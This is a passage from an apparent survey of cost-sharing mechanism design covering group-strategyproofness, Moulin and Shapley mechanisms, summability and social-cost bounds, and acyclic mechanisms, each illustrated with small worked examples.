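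Moulin found a richer family of coalition-proof methods for supermodular costs, where each person adds more to the cost as the group grows. In these methods, people take turns in an order fixed in advance, receive one unit at a time, and pay what each unit adds to the cost. The generator mechanism is a small example in which Elsa goes first and Finn second.

### Ties and the converse

Nicole Immorlica, Mohammad Mahdian and Vahab Mirrokni proved a partial converse that does not depend on the cost function. As Schoppmann summarises it, any group-strategyproof mechanism that always serves indifferent people must have cross-monotonic prices and be a Moulin mechanism.

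Group-strategyproofness requires the prices to be cross-monotonic, meaning that nobody's price falls when someone else leaves. To see why, let i and j be any two members of any group S. Suppose everyone in S except j bids enough to guarantee service, everyone outside S declines, and j's value is exactly j's price in S. Since the mechanism serves indifferent people, it serves all of S. If i would pay less without j, then j could decline without losing anything, and i would gain. Group-strategyproofness rules this out.

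*Group Strategyproof Cost Sharing* (Juarez, 2012) characterises the group-strategyproof mechanisms under two opposite rules for indifferent people. If indifferent people always get the service, the group-strategyproof mechanisms are exactly those with cross-monotonic prices. If they never get it, the group-strategyproof mechanisms are exactly the sequential ones, which approach people one at a time, like the mechanism for Elsa and Finn. Neither result depends on the cost function. Juarez recommends cross-monotonic mechanisms when the designer wants to treat people symmetrically, and sequential ones when the good is scarce.

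*More Powerful and Simpler Cost-Sharing Methods* (Penna and Ventre, 2004) presented a way to build group-strategyproof mechanisms without cross-monotonic prices. Schoppmann objects that a family of mechanisms from Penna and Ventre, and another from Immorlica and colleagues, are group-strategyproof only if people cannot choose to stay out.

Suppose the market always gives Elsa free power, whatever she bids, and charges Finn the full 10. Elsa can't affect the outcome, and Finn can affect it only by accepting or refusing his price. But if Elsa can decline the power and has no use for it, she can lower Finn's price to 3 without losing anything. Letting people opt out therefore makes group-strategyproofness a stronger requirement.

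### Fence monotonicity

The results so far assume either submodular costs or a fixed rule for ties, but a full characterisation has to work without either. Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni identified one condition that every group-strategyproof price list must satisfy, which they called semi-cross-monotonicity. When one person leaves a group, the others' prices may rise or fall, but one cannot rise while another falls.

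This condition is not sufficient. Pountourakis's slides on *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing* include an example with three people, here called Gita, Hugo and Iris. Gita bids enough to guarantee that she is served, so only the groups that include her matter.

| Group served | Gita pays | Hugo pays | Iris pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 10 | – | – |
| Gita and Hugo | 20 | 10 | – |
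| Gita and Iris | 20 | – | 20 |
| All three | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If Hugo values the service at 10 and Iris values it at 15, some coalition can manipulate the mechanism whichever group it serves. If it serves all three, Hugo gains nothing and can decline. Iris would then have to pay 20, so she would drop out too, and Gita's price would fall from 20 to 10. Gita and Hugo therefore have a successful coalition. Any other group must leave out Iris, because she won't pay 20. She and Hugo can then bid high enough to guarantee that all three get the service, so Iris gains 5 and Hugo loses nothing.

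Pountourakis and Vidali replace semi-cross-monotonicity with a stronger condition, fence monotonicity, that is necessary and sufficient. For a group U and a smaller group L inside it, χ*(i, L, U) is the lowest price that person i pays in any outcome that serves everyone in L and nobody outside U. The price list is fence monotonic if three conditions hold for every such L and U.

1. At least one of the allowed groups charges all its members their lowest prices.
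2. Each person in U but not in L belongs to at least one allowed group in which everyone outside L pays their lowest price. Members of L may pay more.
3. If a group C inside U charges some member i less than χ*(i, L, U), then one or more members of L who are missing from C could join it and each pay exactly their own lowest price.

The third condition gives the property its name. Person i would like the mechanism to serve only C, because i would then pay less. But if the members of L outside C value the service at more than their lowest prices, they would gain by joining, and their presence blocks, or "fences off", the outcome that i prefers.

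In Elsa and Finn's example, let L contain only Elsa and U contain both. Under the equal split, Finn pays 5 whenever Elsa has power but only 3 when served alone. The third condition then requires that Elsa be able to join him at her lowest price, which is 3. Joining costs her 5, so the condition fails. When Elsa always pays 3 and Finn pays 7 for joint service, she can join him at her lowest price, and the condition holds. In the three-person example, Iris cannot fence off the outcome in which Gita pays 10, because joining Gita alone costs Iris 20 and her lowest price is 10.

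Cross-monotonic prices satisfy all three conditions. Everyone in U pays their lowest price when the mechanism serves all of U, which satisfies the first two. No smaller group gives anyone a lower price, so the third never applies.

### From prices to a mechanism

A fence-monotonic price list does not by itself determine whom to serve. Pountourakis and Vidali's "fencing mechanisms" find a pair of groups, L and U, that fits the bids. Everyone in L must bid more than their lowest price, and everyone else in U must bid exactly theirs. There must also be no group outside U whose members would all accept the lowest prices they would face if the group were added to U. Exactly one such pair exists for every set of bids. The mechanism then serves L and whichever indifferent members of U allow everyone served to pay their lowest price. Pountourakis and Vidali prove that a mechanism is group-strategyproof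 if and only if it works this way.

A Moulin mechanism is the special case in which U is the whole group served and L contains those who strictly gain. Because the theorem makes no assumption about costs, one can also use it to identify services for which every group-strategyproof mechanism, Moulin or not, recovers the cost badly.

Schoppmann's "symmetric mechanisms" are group-strategyproof but can use prices that are not cross-monotonic. He designed them mainly for services whose cost depends only on the number of people served. They rank everyone in advance, then choose among the groups whose members can all afford their prices. They pick the group that is best for the highest-ranked person, break ties in favor of the next person, and so on down the ranking. In one of his examples, the lowest-ranked of five people pays 2 alone, 4 with one other person, 3 with two or three others, and 1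 when all five get the service.

These alternatives can be harder to run. A Moulin mechanism needs at most as many rounds of offers as there are people. For fencing mechanisms in general, Pountourakis and Vidali knew of no way to avoid a search whose length can grow exponentially with the number of people.

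## Social cost and the efficiency a Moulin mechanism loses

Moulin and Shenker prove that when costs are submodular, a Moulin mechanism that balances its budget exactly never serves anyone outside the efficient group, so all the welfare it loses comes from people it turns away. At the film screening, which costs 60, the loss was 10 when only Dev dropped out and 33 when everyone did. Comparing mechanisms requires knowing how large such losses can get and what to measure them against.

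### Why no mechanism can guarantee a share of the best welfare

Joan Feigenbaum, Arvind Krishnamurthy, Rahul Sami and Scott Shenker proved that no strategyproof mechanism with an approximately balanced budget can guarantee any positive fraction of the first-best welfare. *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (Dobzinski and Ovadia, 2018) gives a short proof with two people.

Suppose the screening costs 60 and Ana and Ben each value it at 60. Serving both gives welfare of 60 and every other outcome gives zero, so a mechanism that guarantees any positive share of the maximum welfare must serve both. At least one of them has to pay something, so say Ana pays 30.

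Suppose Ana values the screening at only 15. Ben's bid has not changed, so Ana's threshold is still 30 and a strategyproof mechanism does not serve her. Welfare is then zero whether or not Ben attends, because his value only matches the cost. Serving both would give a welfare of 15. The argument works for any positive price, since we can set Ana's value at half of it.

The trouble comes from welfare being a difference between two large numbers. In the second case the efficient outcome is worth 75 and costs 60, so one small mistake wipes out the whole gain. Roughgarden and Sundararajan therefore compare the loss with the cost of the efficient group, S*, instead of with its welfare. They call a mechanism ρ-approximate if, for all possible values,

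W(S*) − W(S) ≤ ρ · C(S*),

where S is the group that the mechanism serves and W(S) is the value that its members place on the service minus C(S).

### Social cost

The same guarantee can be stated as a ratio if we replace welfare with social cost. The social cost of serving S is the cost incurred plus the value lost by those not served:

π(S) = C(S) + v(U \ S).

Here v(U \ S) is the total value of everyone outside S. Since v(U \ S) = v(U) − v(S), social cost equals v(U) − W(S). Because v(U) does not depend on whom the mechanism serves, a group with higher welfare always has lower social cost.

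In the original screening example, the mechanism serves everyone but Dev, for a social cost of 60 + 10 = 70. Serving all four would have a social cost of 60, so the ratio is about 1.17. When Cara's value is 18 and nobody attends, the social cost is 93 and the ratio is 1.55.

The social cost of a ρ-approximate mechanism is at most ρ + 1 times the optimal social cost. The difference between the two equals the welfare the mechanism loses, which is at most ρ · C(S*), and C(S*) is part of the optimal social cost.

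One could object that this change of scale makes a bad outcome look close to optimal. Suppose Ana values the screening at 15 and Ben values it at 60. A mechanism that serves nobody achieves none of the available welfare, yet its social cost is 75, only 1.25 times the optimum of 60.

The ratio also depends on people who should not get the service. Suppose Alice values water at 10,000 and George at 3,000, and the Shapley mechanism connects only Alice. The social cost is 11,000 and the optimum is 9,000, a ratio of 1.22. If we add a distant neighbour who values water at 20,000 but would cost another 50,000 to connect, both figures rise by 20,000 and the ratio falls to 1.07, although the welfare loss is still 2,000.

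Roughgarden and Sundararajan defend the measure as the smallest change that makes ratios possible. Any replacement for welfare should rank outcomes the same way, and adding a constant distorts the scale less than most alternatives. Examples from Feigenbaum and her co-authors rule out any constant smaller than v(S*), the value of the efficient group. Using v(U) keeps the efficient group out of the objective, but the ratio guarantees also hold with v(S*), which would remove the distant neighbour from the calculation. The second objection therefore applies more to ratios computed for particular cases than to the worst-case theorems.

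### Summability

The largest possible loss depends on a single property of the price list. Take any group S and add its members one at a time, in any order. As each person joins, write down the price the list gives that person in the group so far, and ignore later reductions. The list is α-summable if the total never exceeds α times the cost of serving S:

χ(i₁, S₁) + χ(i₂, S₂) + … + χ(i_k, S_k) ≤ α · C(S),

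where k is the number of people in S, i_ℓ is the ℓth person to join and S_ℓ contains the first ℓ people. The condition has to hold for every group and every order.

If people join the screening one at a time and split the cost equally, the first faces a price of 60 on joining, the second 30, the third 20 and the fourth 15. These prices total 125, or 2.08 times the cost. Under Shapley prices for the pipe, the total is 12,000 whether Alice joins first (8,000 + 4,000) or George does (7,000 + 5,000). That is 4/3 of the 9,000 cost.

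Roughgarden and Sundararajan prove that if a price list is cross-monotonic, α-summable and always covers the cost, its Moulin mechanism loses at most (α − 1) · C(S*) in welfare. Its social cost is therefore at most α times the optimum. For the pipe, the bound is one-third of 9,000, which is the worst-case loss of 3,000 mentioned earlier. The factor α may depend on group size, in which case the bound uses the size of the efficient group, S*. If only ten people in a town of 10,000 should get the service, the bound uses the α for a group of ten.

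The converse is easier to prove. The proof takes the group and order with the largest total, sets each member's value just below the price written down when that person joined, and gives everyone else a value of zero. The last person to join refuses first, then the second to last, and so on until nobody remains. The members' values add up to almost α · C(S), and serving them would have cost C(S), so the mechanism loses almost (α − 1) · C(S).

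This construction needs every price to be positive. Suppose one person always pays nothing and so never leaves. The list may contain very bad prices for groups without this person, which the mechanism never uses but which still count towards summability. Roughgarden and Sundararajan restore the equivalence for such lists by requiring the loss bound to hold for every smaller problem left after removing some of the people.

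### The mechanism as a descent

The proof of the upper bound treats the mechanism as a greedy algorithm that takes one downhill step after another. The quantity it reduces is not social cost itself but a stand-in, called a potential function, in which the written-down prices replace the true cost:

Φ(S) = v(U \ S) + χ(i₁, S₁) + … + χ(i_k, S_k).

The order here reverses the order in which the mechanism removes people, so the next person to leave is always last in the list. When that person leaves, Φ gains their value and loses the price they just refused. The price was higher than the value, so Φ falls.

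The table follows the screening when the four values are 40, 25, 18 and 10.

| Still in the group | Potential Φ | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev | 125 | 60 |
| Ana, Ben, Cara | 120 | 70 |
| Ana, Ben | 118 | 88 |
| Ana | 113 | 113 |
| Nobody | 93 | 93 |

The potential falls at every step, while the social cost rises from 60 to 113 before dropping to 93. The mechanism does badly because it descends the potential rather than the social cost. However, the potential started at 125 and is never below the social cost, so the social cost could not have ended above 125.

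The general proof uses the same comparison. Suppose for simplicity that the final group M lies inside the efficient group S*. We can then get from S* to M by removing people in the order in which the mechanism removed them. Each person's group is now a subset of the one in which they refused, so by cross-monotonicity their price is at least as high, and removing them still lowers Φ. Therefore Φ(M) ≤ Φ(S*).

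At the lower end, Φ(M) is at least π(M), because each member's written-down price is at least that member's final price and the final prices cover the cost. At the upper end, summability limits Φ(S*) to v(U \ S*) + α · C(S*). Putting these together gives

π(M) ≤ v(U \ S*) + α · C(S*) = π(S*) + (α − 1) · C(S*).

### The worst case for equal shares

The standard bad case is an excludable public project that costs 1, with n people whose values are just below 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n. The equal-share mechanism first offers everyone a price of 1/n, which the last person refuses. The price rises to 1/(n − 1), the next person refuses, and so on until the first person refuses to pay the full cost alone.

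Nobody gets the project, so the social cost is the sum of all the values, which is close to

H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

Serving everyone would have a social cost of 1. With five people, the mechanism's social cost approaches 2.28 times that. For a screening that costs 60, the five values would be just below 60, 30, 20, 15 and 12, and the mechanism would forgo welfare of almost 77.

The sum H_n, called the nth harmonic number, grows roughly like the natural logarithm of n. It is 2.93 for ten people, 5.19 for a hundred and about 14.4 for a million. The guarantee therefore weakens slowly as the group grows, but no fixed factor holds for groups of every size.

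The loss in this example would also disappear if the person with the lowest value were willing to pay exactly 12 for the screening instead of a fraction less, because all five would then accept the first offer. H_n bounds the worst case, so we can infer little from it about how well equal sharing does on typical values.

The bound is most useful when the service is worth much more than it costs. Suppose the efficient group values the service at no less than four times its cost, so its welfare is at least three times the cost. With five people, equal sharing loses at most 1.28 times the cost, so it achieves at least 57% of the first-best welfare. Roughgarden and Sundararajan show more generally that if the first-best welfare is at least η times the cost, a ρ-approximate mechanism achieves at least a fraction 1 − ρ/η of it. This gives no positive guarantee when η is no larger than ρ.

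Other price lists can do much worse on the same project. Suppose five people each value the screening at just under 60, and the mechanism asks them in a fixed order to pay the full 60. Each refuses, so no one is served and the loss is almost 240. With equal shares, all five would have been served for 12 each.

### Why Shapley prices have the smallest worst case

Before anyone defined summability, Moulin and Shenker showed that the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss, measured in money rather than as a ratio. The pipe example shows why.

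| Price list | Total if Alice joins first | Total if George joins first | Worst welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 12,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Egalitarian | 12,500 | 11,500 | 3,500 |
| Fixed order, Alice pays in full | 9,000 | 15,000 | 6,000 |
| Fixed order, George pays in full | 15,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |

The totals are sums of written-down prices, and the worst loss is the larger total minus the 9,000 cost. In every row the two totals average 12,000, however the designer splits each group's cost. This is because, across all orders, each member of a group is equally likely to be the last to join it, so the prices written down for the last arrival average to an equal share of the group's cost.

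Therefore, no method's worst total can be below the average. With Shapley prices, the worst total equals the average because the total is the same in every order. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell discovered this property, and Moulin and Shenker show that no other method has it. The argument doesn't rely on fairness, the usual reason for choosing the Shapley value.

The average also gives a formula for the Shapley mechanism's worst loss with n potential users:

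Σ [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] × C(S) − C(U),

where the sum runs over every nonempty group S. For the pipe, all three groups have a weight of one-half, so the loss is 4,000 + 3,500 + 4,500 − 9,000 = 3,000. On a fixed network tree, the formula reduces to a sum over links. A link that p people depend on adds its cost times H_p − 1, so a link with only one user adds nothing.

Because a subgroup never costs more to serve than the whole group, the average total for k people is at most H_k times the cost of serving them. The Shapley mechanism's social cost is therefore at most H_k times the optimum, where k is the size of the efficient group, for every submodular cost function. No Moulin mechanism that covers its cost can guarantee a smaller factor across all submodular problems. On a public project that costs 1, every group of size k has a member who pays at least 1/k. Ordering people so that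 such a member is the last to join each group gives a total of at least H_n.

For many cost functions the loss is smaller. If serving n people costs √n, so that a hundred people cost ten times as much as one, Shapley prices are roughly 2-summable. The mechanism then loses at most about the cost of the efficient group, whatever the group's size. The logarithm appears when one fixed cost dominates, as in the screening example.

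Moulin and Shenker's formula also allows a numerical comparison between the Shapley mechanism's worst welfare loss and VCG's deficit, which never exceeds the cost of serving everyone. On a public project, the Shapley mechanism's worst loss first exceeds that cost with four people, at 1.08 times the cost. Depending on the submodular cost function, VCG's worst deficit can be up to n times the Shapley mechanism's worst loss, or that loss can be up to H_n − 1 times the deficit.

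To shorten the Shapley price calculation for large groups, Roughgarden and Sundararajan suggest drawing a moderate number of random orders in advance and averaging only over those. The resulting prices are always cross-monotonic, and their summability is very likely close to H_k.

### Networks that can change shape

Moulin and Shenker's ranking compares mechanisms for one submodular cost function at a time. Summability also allows comparisons between problems, including those whose costs are not submodular. An important example is the Steiner tree problem, in which the planner seeks the cheapest network connecting a chosen group to a source and may use a different network for each group.

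Kamal Jain and Vijay Vazirani designed a cross-monotonic price list for this problem. In their method, each set of people not yet connected to the source accumulates cost at one unit per unit of time, and its members split that cost equally. Sets merge as they link up, so each member's share of the new cost falls. A person's price stops rising once their set reaches the source. The prices match the cost to within a factor of 2, and no cross-monotonic method can guarantee a better factor.

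Roughgarden and Sundararajan prove that the summability of these prices grows no faster than the square of log k. An example shows how a squared logarithm can arise. A road of length 1 has the source at one end and √n people at the other. Another √n people join at the midpoint, then √n more at the middle of each half, and so on, halving the gaps until all n people have a place. Everyone is on the same road, so the network costs 1 at every stage.

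When people join in that order, the first member of a crowd at distance c from the nearest earlier crowd pays roughly c, the second c/2 and the third c/3. The crowd's total is therefore about c times a harmonic number, which grows like log n. Each round of halving doubles the number of new crowds and halves their distances, so every round adds a similar amount. The number of rounds also grows like log n, so the total over all rounds grows like (log n)².

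Changing the price list does not avoid this. Roughgarden and Sundararajan replace each stretch of road with many parallel routes, each with its own crowd at the midpoint. When all the crowds are present, the prices must cover the cost of all the routes, which means that many crowds must pay a substantial share. Cross-monotonicity prevents those crowds from paying less when most of the others are absent. There is then a single road along which prices are as high as in the example. Every Moulin mechanism that recovers its cost to within a constant factor therefore has a worst case of order log² k.

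The upper and lower bounds match only in their rate of growth. With the constants from the proof, the upper bound is 8 × (ln k + 1) × (4 log₂ k + 5). A much cruder argument gives an upper bound of k, because nobody's price ever exceeds the cost of connecting the whole group. The first bound is smaller only when k reaches about 3,900, so it isn't useful for a village.

Facility location is one of the easier problems. The planner opens some facilities, each at a fixed cost, and connects every person served to one of them. Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2018) prove in *Approximately Efficient Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* that a known Moulin mechanism stays within a factor of order log k of the lowest social cost. All these problems have Moulin mechanisms that recover their cost to within a constant factor, so comparing budget balance alone would not show that Steiner trees are harder.

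### Charging less than the cost

Moulin mechanisms lose welfare because their prices are too high, so lower prices should help. They did at the screening, where all four people accepted a price of 10 and their payments covered two-thirds of the cost.

However, low prices can also lead to a screening that costs more than it is worth. If the four people value the screening at only 10 each, they all still accept, and the organisers spend 60 on something worth 40. The social cost is then 1.5 times what it would be with no screening. In general, a Moulin mechanism that may recover as little as 1/γ of its cost cannot guarantee a social cost below γ times the optimum.

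Suppose a price list always collects at least 1/γ of the cost and never more than the full cost. Roughgarden and Sundararajan prove that its social cost is at most max{γ, α + γ − 1} times the optimum. Dividing prices by γ also divides α by γ, so the designer can accept a larger γ in exchange for a smaller α. For submodular costs, they divide the Shapley prices by √H_n, which lowers the bound from H_n to 2√H_n − 1.

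For a thousand people, the guarantee improves from 7.49 to 4.47, but the mechanism may recover only 37% of the cost. For five people, it improves only from 2.28 to 2.02, and the mechanism may recover only two thirds of the cost. For a small group, the improvement is too small to justify the shortfall, particularly since someone outside the group has to pay it.

Larger discounts reduce the logarithmic loss but do not eliminate it. A discount of γ reduces the loss from turning people away by at most a factor of about γ, while the loss from serving too many people rises to γ. For any discount, at least one of these losses is at least of order √(log k). For Steiner trees, the same trade-off lowers the bound from order log² k to order log k at best.

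### Whether any truthful mechanism does better

The lower bounds above apply only to Moulin mechanisms. In *Is Shapley Cost Sharing Optimal?*, Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues (2008) proved the first lower bound for all truthful cost-sharing mechanisms. Even for a public project, the worst-case social cost grows at least in proportion to log n. The bound also covers mechanisms that are randomized, make honesty the best choice only on average, or only approximately balance the budget.

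A calculation with random values shows why no choice of prices can avoid this. Suppose the project costs 1 and n people have independent random values. Each person's value is at least x with probability 1/(4nx), for x between 1/(4n) and 1/4. Any price x in that range earns x × 1/(4nx) = 1/(4n) per person on average, and no other price earns more. In a truthful mechanism, a person's own bid cannot affect the price they are offered, so the mechanism collects at most 1/4 on average from the whole group. Since it must collect 1 whenever it serves anyone, it can serve people at most a quarter of the time.

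The group's total value averages (1 + ln n)/4, and in a very large group it usually differs from that average by only a small fraction. Most of the time, then, the mechanism serves nobody and the social cost is about (1 + ln n)/4, although serving everyone would cost 1. For a million people the social cost is about 3.7, compared with the 14.4 that the Shapley mechanism guarantees. A better mechanism could lower the constant, but the social cost would still grow logarithmically. Dobzinski and Ovadia note that the original proof also covers mechanisms that collect more than the cost, so overcharging would not help either.

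Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues obtain a sharper result for a narrower class of mechanisms, those that are truthful, deterministic and budget-balanced and that satisfy equal treatment, meaning that people who bid alike are treated alike. In the journal version (2018), they state that the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss in this class. On a public project, the Shapley mechanism is the equal-share mechanism.

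*On Cost Sharing in the Provision of a Binary and Excludable Public Good* (Massó, Nicolò and colleagues, 2015) relaxes these conditions by dropping equal treatment and letting mechanisms collect more than the cost. Even then, with two people, no deterministic strategyproof mechanism does better than equal sharing.

To see this, suppose some mechanism for the screening always loses less than 30, the worst-case loss under equal shares. When Ana's value is just below 60 and Ben's is just below 30, the mechanism must serve someone, or it would lose almost 30. Neither can cover the cost alone, so it serves both, and Ben pays less than 30. By the same argument with the values swapped, Ana pays less than 30 when Ben's value is just below 60. Now let both values be just below 60. Each price depends only on the other person's bid, so both pay less than 30, and the mechanism runs a deficit.

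With three people, Massó and colleagues reduced the worst loss from 5/6 of the cost to 4/5, or from 50 to 48 for the screening, by slightly adjusting the equal-share thresholds. The adjusted mechanism still treats people symmetrically, but it sometimes collects more than the cost.

It can also exclude someone while serving a person with a lower value, and it can drop someone when values rise. When the three people value the screening at 24, 42 and 20, it serves the second and third but excludes the first, who values it more than the third does. When the values rise to 60, 60 and 22, it excludes the third person. Massó and colleagues prove that any mechanism that beats equal sharing's worst case must have both defects. A saving of 2 out of 50 hardly seems enough to justify either of them.

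Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues show that a randomised mechanism can have a strictly better guarantee than any deterministic one. With two people, for example, the organisers could draw Ana's price at random between 0 and 60 and ask Ben for the rest. If one of them refused, the other would have to pay the full 60 to take part. Each draw gives an ordinary Moulin mechanism, so bidding truthfully is best whatever the draw, and the payments always equal the cost.

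If Ana's value is just below 60 and Ben's is just below 30, both accept whenever Ana's price falls between 30 and 60, which happens half the time. The average loss is about 15, compared with 30 under equal sharing, and no other pair of values makes the average loss larger than 15. But the random split can do worse than equal sharing in easy cases. If both value the screening at 45, equal sharing always serves them, while the random split fails to serve them half the time.

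These results all assume that each person submits one bid. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods under Sybil strategies* (Mazorra, 2023) considers people who can create extra identities, as they often can online, and finds that existing cost-sharing mechanisms do not prevent this. Suppose Ana values the screening at 50 and Ben at 25. Under equal sharing, Ben refuses to pay 30, Ana refuses to pay the full 60 alone, and nobody attends. If Ana also bids under a second name, the price falls to 20 per name. Ben pays 20, Ana pays 40 for her two places, and both are better off.

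## Where cross-monotonic prices fail, and the mechanisms that relax them

A Moulin mechanism needs cross-monotonic prices. For submodular costs, the Shapley value gives cross-monotonic prices that cover the cost exactly, but for many other costs no such prices exist. *Cost Sharing Schemes* (Sabharwal, 2005), notes from a lecture by Nicole Immorlica, shows the problem with costs like the following. Suppose a generator costs 1 and can power up to two homes, so three homes need two generators. If prices cover the cost exactly, any two homes served on their own pay 1 in total. By cross-monotonicity, those two homes still pay at most 1 in total when the third joins. Adding up the three pairs counts each home twice, so the three homes pay at most 1.5 in total towards a cost of 2.

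### How little cross-monotonic prices can recover

The shortfall can be far larger than a quarter. Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni (2008) found limits for several standard problems. In set cover, a provider chooses among packages, each serving certain users at a certain cost, to find the cheapest collection that serves everyone chosen. With k users, cross-monotonic prices may recover no more than a fraction of order 1/√k of the cost. The limit is of order 1/k^(1/3) for vertex cover, the special case in which exactly two packages serve each user, and one-third for facility location, where connection costs behave like distances.

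The proof of the set-cover limit uses 100 users arranged in ten rows of ten. For every way of choosing one user from each row, a package costing 1 serves those ten users. Serving all ten users in one row, plus one user from each of the other nine rows, costs 10 because each package serves only one user in the full row, so the provider needs ten packages.

The nine users from other rows could all share one package, so by cross-monotonicity they pay at most 1 in total. Each user in the full row pays no more than they would in a group of ten made up of that user and the nine outsiders. Such a group costs 1, so its members pay 0.10 each on average. Some may pay more than others, but if we choose the row and the outsiders at random, the users in the full row also pay at most 0.10 each on average, or 1 in total. The average revenue is therefore at most 2. Every group made up of a full row and nine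 outsiders costs 10, so at least one such group pays no more than a fifth of its cost. With k users in √k rows, the cost is √k and the average revenue is still at most 2.

Sabharwal's notes give the facility-location proof, which has the same structure. Suppose 100 districts have 10,000 houses each. For every way of choosing one house from each district, there is a site where a well costs 3 to dig. A pipe from that well to any of the chosen houses costs 1, and a pipe to any other house costs 3. The provider serves one whole district and one house from each of the other 99.

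One well can reach the 99 outside houses and one house in the full district for 1 each. The remaining 9,999 pipes cost 3 each. Another well would cost 3 and save only 2, so the cheapest total is 30,100. But a group with one house from each district costs only 103, or 1.03 per house. Cross-monotonic prices therefore collect at most 10,300 on average from the full district and 102 from the outside houses, about 35% of the cost. As the districts grow in number and size, this share approaches one-third. A method by Pál and Tardos recovers a third, so the limit cannot be lowered.

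These limits come partly from cross-monotonicity itself and partly from the weaker requirement that prices be in the core, meaning that no subgroup pays more than it would cost to serve alone. In the generator example, the limit follows from the core requirement alone. The example is an instance of edge cover, a problem in which each link in a network costs 1 and every user must be at the end of a chosen link. Sabharwal notes that core prices can always recover two-thirds of the cost in edge cover, whereas cross-monotonic prices cannot guarantee more than half.

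A designer could scale up all the prices until they always covered the cost, but some groups would then pay far too much. In the example with ten rows, at least one group that costs 1 to serve would have to pay 5 or more. If its members valued the service at just less than their prices, they would all refuse it, and the social cost would be almost 5 instead of 1. Georgiou and Swamy use this argument in *Black-Box Reductions for Cost-Sharing Mechanism Design* to show that when cross-monotonic prices recover only a small part of the cost, every Moulin mechanism that covers its cost also has a poor guarantee on social cost.

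### Making the offers in order

Mehta and colleagues found that a price may safely fall when someone leaves, as long as the person who benefits has not yet been offered the higher price. Their acyclic mechanisms use a price list and an order of offers for each group. In each round, the mechanism makes offers in that order until someone refuses. It then removes that person permanently and starts a new round with everyone else. It stops when everyone left accepts.

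In a small set-cover problem, with costs from one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, Jack, Kim and Leo want a radio signal. A west mast costs 4 and reaches Jack and Kim, and an east mast costs 6 and reaches Kim and Leo. Jack or Leo could instead have a private antenna for 8.

A standard approximation algorithm sets the prices. Everyone's price starts at zero and rises at the same rate. Once the prices of the people a mast can reach add up to the mast's cost, the provider builds it and those people's prices stop rising. The mechanism makes its offers in the order the prices stop.

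| Group | Jack pays | Kim pays | Leo pays | Masts built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 2 | 4 | West and east |
| Jack and Kim | 2 | 2 | – | West |
| Kim and Leo | – | 3 | 3 | East |

With all three present, Jack and Kim pay for the west mast when their prices reach 2. Leo's price keeps rising to 4, which together with Kim's 2 equals the cost of the east mast. If Jack leaves, Leo's price drops from 4 to 3, so the prices are not cross-monotonic.

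Suppose Jack values the signal at 1, Kim at 5 and Leo at 3.5. Jack refuses the opening price of 2, and the round ends before Leo receives an offer. In the next round, Kim and Leo each accept 3, which pays for the east mast. If the mechanism instead made every offer at once and removed everyone who refused, Leo would refuse 4 and be removed. He could do better by accepting 4 anyway and then paying 3.

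### Why the order protects honest bidders

The order has to satisfy two conditions for every group. When people later in the order leave, the prices of those before them must stay the same. When people who receive offers at the same time leave, the others' prices may rise but not fall. No condition applies when someone earlier leaves, because that ends the round before the later offers. The name "acyclic" means that if we draw an arrow from one person to another whenever the first person's departure lowers the second's price, the arrows must not form a loop.

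These conditions ensure that no one's offer ever goes down. When Leo receives an offer, everyone before him has already accepted. Their prices don't change if he or anyone after him leaves, so they stay until the end. So only people at Leo's point in the order or later can still leave, and their leaving never lowers his price.

Suppose a coalition misreports and every member gains. They must all get the service, since someone who goes without it gains nothing. At least one of them must drop out under truthful bidding, because otherwise they would all accept every offer whether or not they lied, and the outcome would be the same. The first member to drop out refuses a price above their true value. The truthful and untruthful runs are identical up to that point, so this member receives the same offer when the coalition lies and cannot pay less later. They then pay more than the service is worth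 to them, which contradicts the assumption that everyone gains. Acyclic mechanisms are therefore weakly group-strategyproof.

They are not always group-strategyproof. If Jack values the signal at exactly 2 and Leo values it at 5, truthful bidding gives all three a signal, and Leo pays 4. Jack could bid zero without losing any utility, and Leo would save 1. Mehta and colleagues show that whenever a joint lie helps one member of a coalition, another member either loses utility or goes without the service. Without side payments, collusion therefore depends on someone giving up the service for no personal gain.

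### What the acyclic mechanisms achieve

When all three people get a signal, they pay 8 towards masts that cost 10, because Kim's 2 counts towards both masts. In vertex cover, each person's price can count towards at most two packages, so the payments always cover at least half the cost, however many users there are. With cross-monotonic prices, the share that can be guaranteed shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows.

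The guarantee on social cost requires that the mechanism make offers from the lowest price to the highest and that the prices be in the core. Suppose the mechanism turns away ℓ people who belong in the efficient group, S*. The first to leave refuses the lowest of the ℓ prices. Those prices add up to at most C(S*), so the first person's value is below C(S*)/ℓ. The next person's value is below C(S*)/(ℓ − 1), and so on. The lost value is therefore at most H_ℓ · C(S*), as it is with equal shares. If payments cover at least 1/β of the cost, the social cost is at most (H_k + β) times the optimum, where k is the number of potential users. For vertex cover, β is 2, so the factor is H_k + 2, or about 7.2 for a hundred users.

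For set cover in general, a user's price can count towards many packages, so Mehta and colleagues analyse a different algorithm. It repeatedly buys the package with the lowest cost per new user and divides the resulting prices by H_k. The payments cover at least 1/H_k of the cost, and the social cost is at most 2H_k times the optimum. For a hundred users, this guarantees about 19% of the cost, so someone else may have to pay the other 81%. Under standard complexity assumptions, no fast mechanism can improve this budget guarantee by more than a constant factor, because no fast algorithm can get that much closer to the cheapest collection.

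For facility location, a related mechanism covers about 62% of the cost, compared with a third for cross-monotonic prices, and its bound on social cost is still of order log k. For Steiner trees, the acyclic mechanism is no better than the best Moulin mechanism. Both cover half the cost and have a social-cost bound of order log² k.

Some pricing algorithms also have no valid order for making offers. In one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, users want to connect pairs of points in a network. Two of them pay 11/8 each when everyone is served, but if either leaves, the other pays about 5/4. Whichever of the two gets the first offer would be quoted 11/8 before knowing whether the other would accept.

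### One offer each: scheduling jobs

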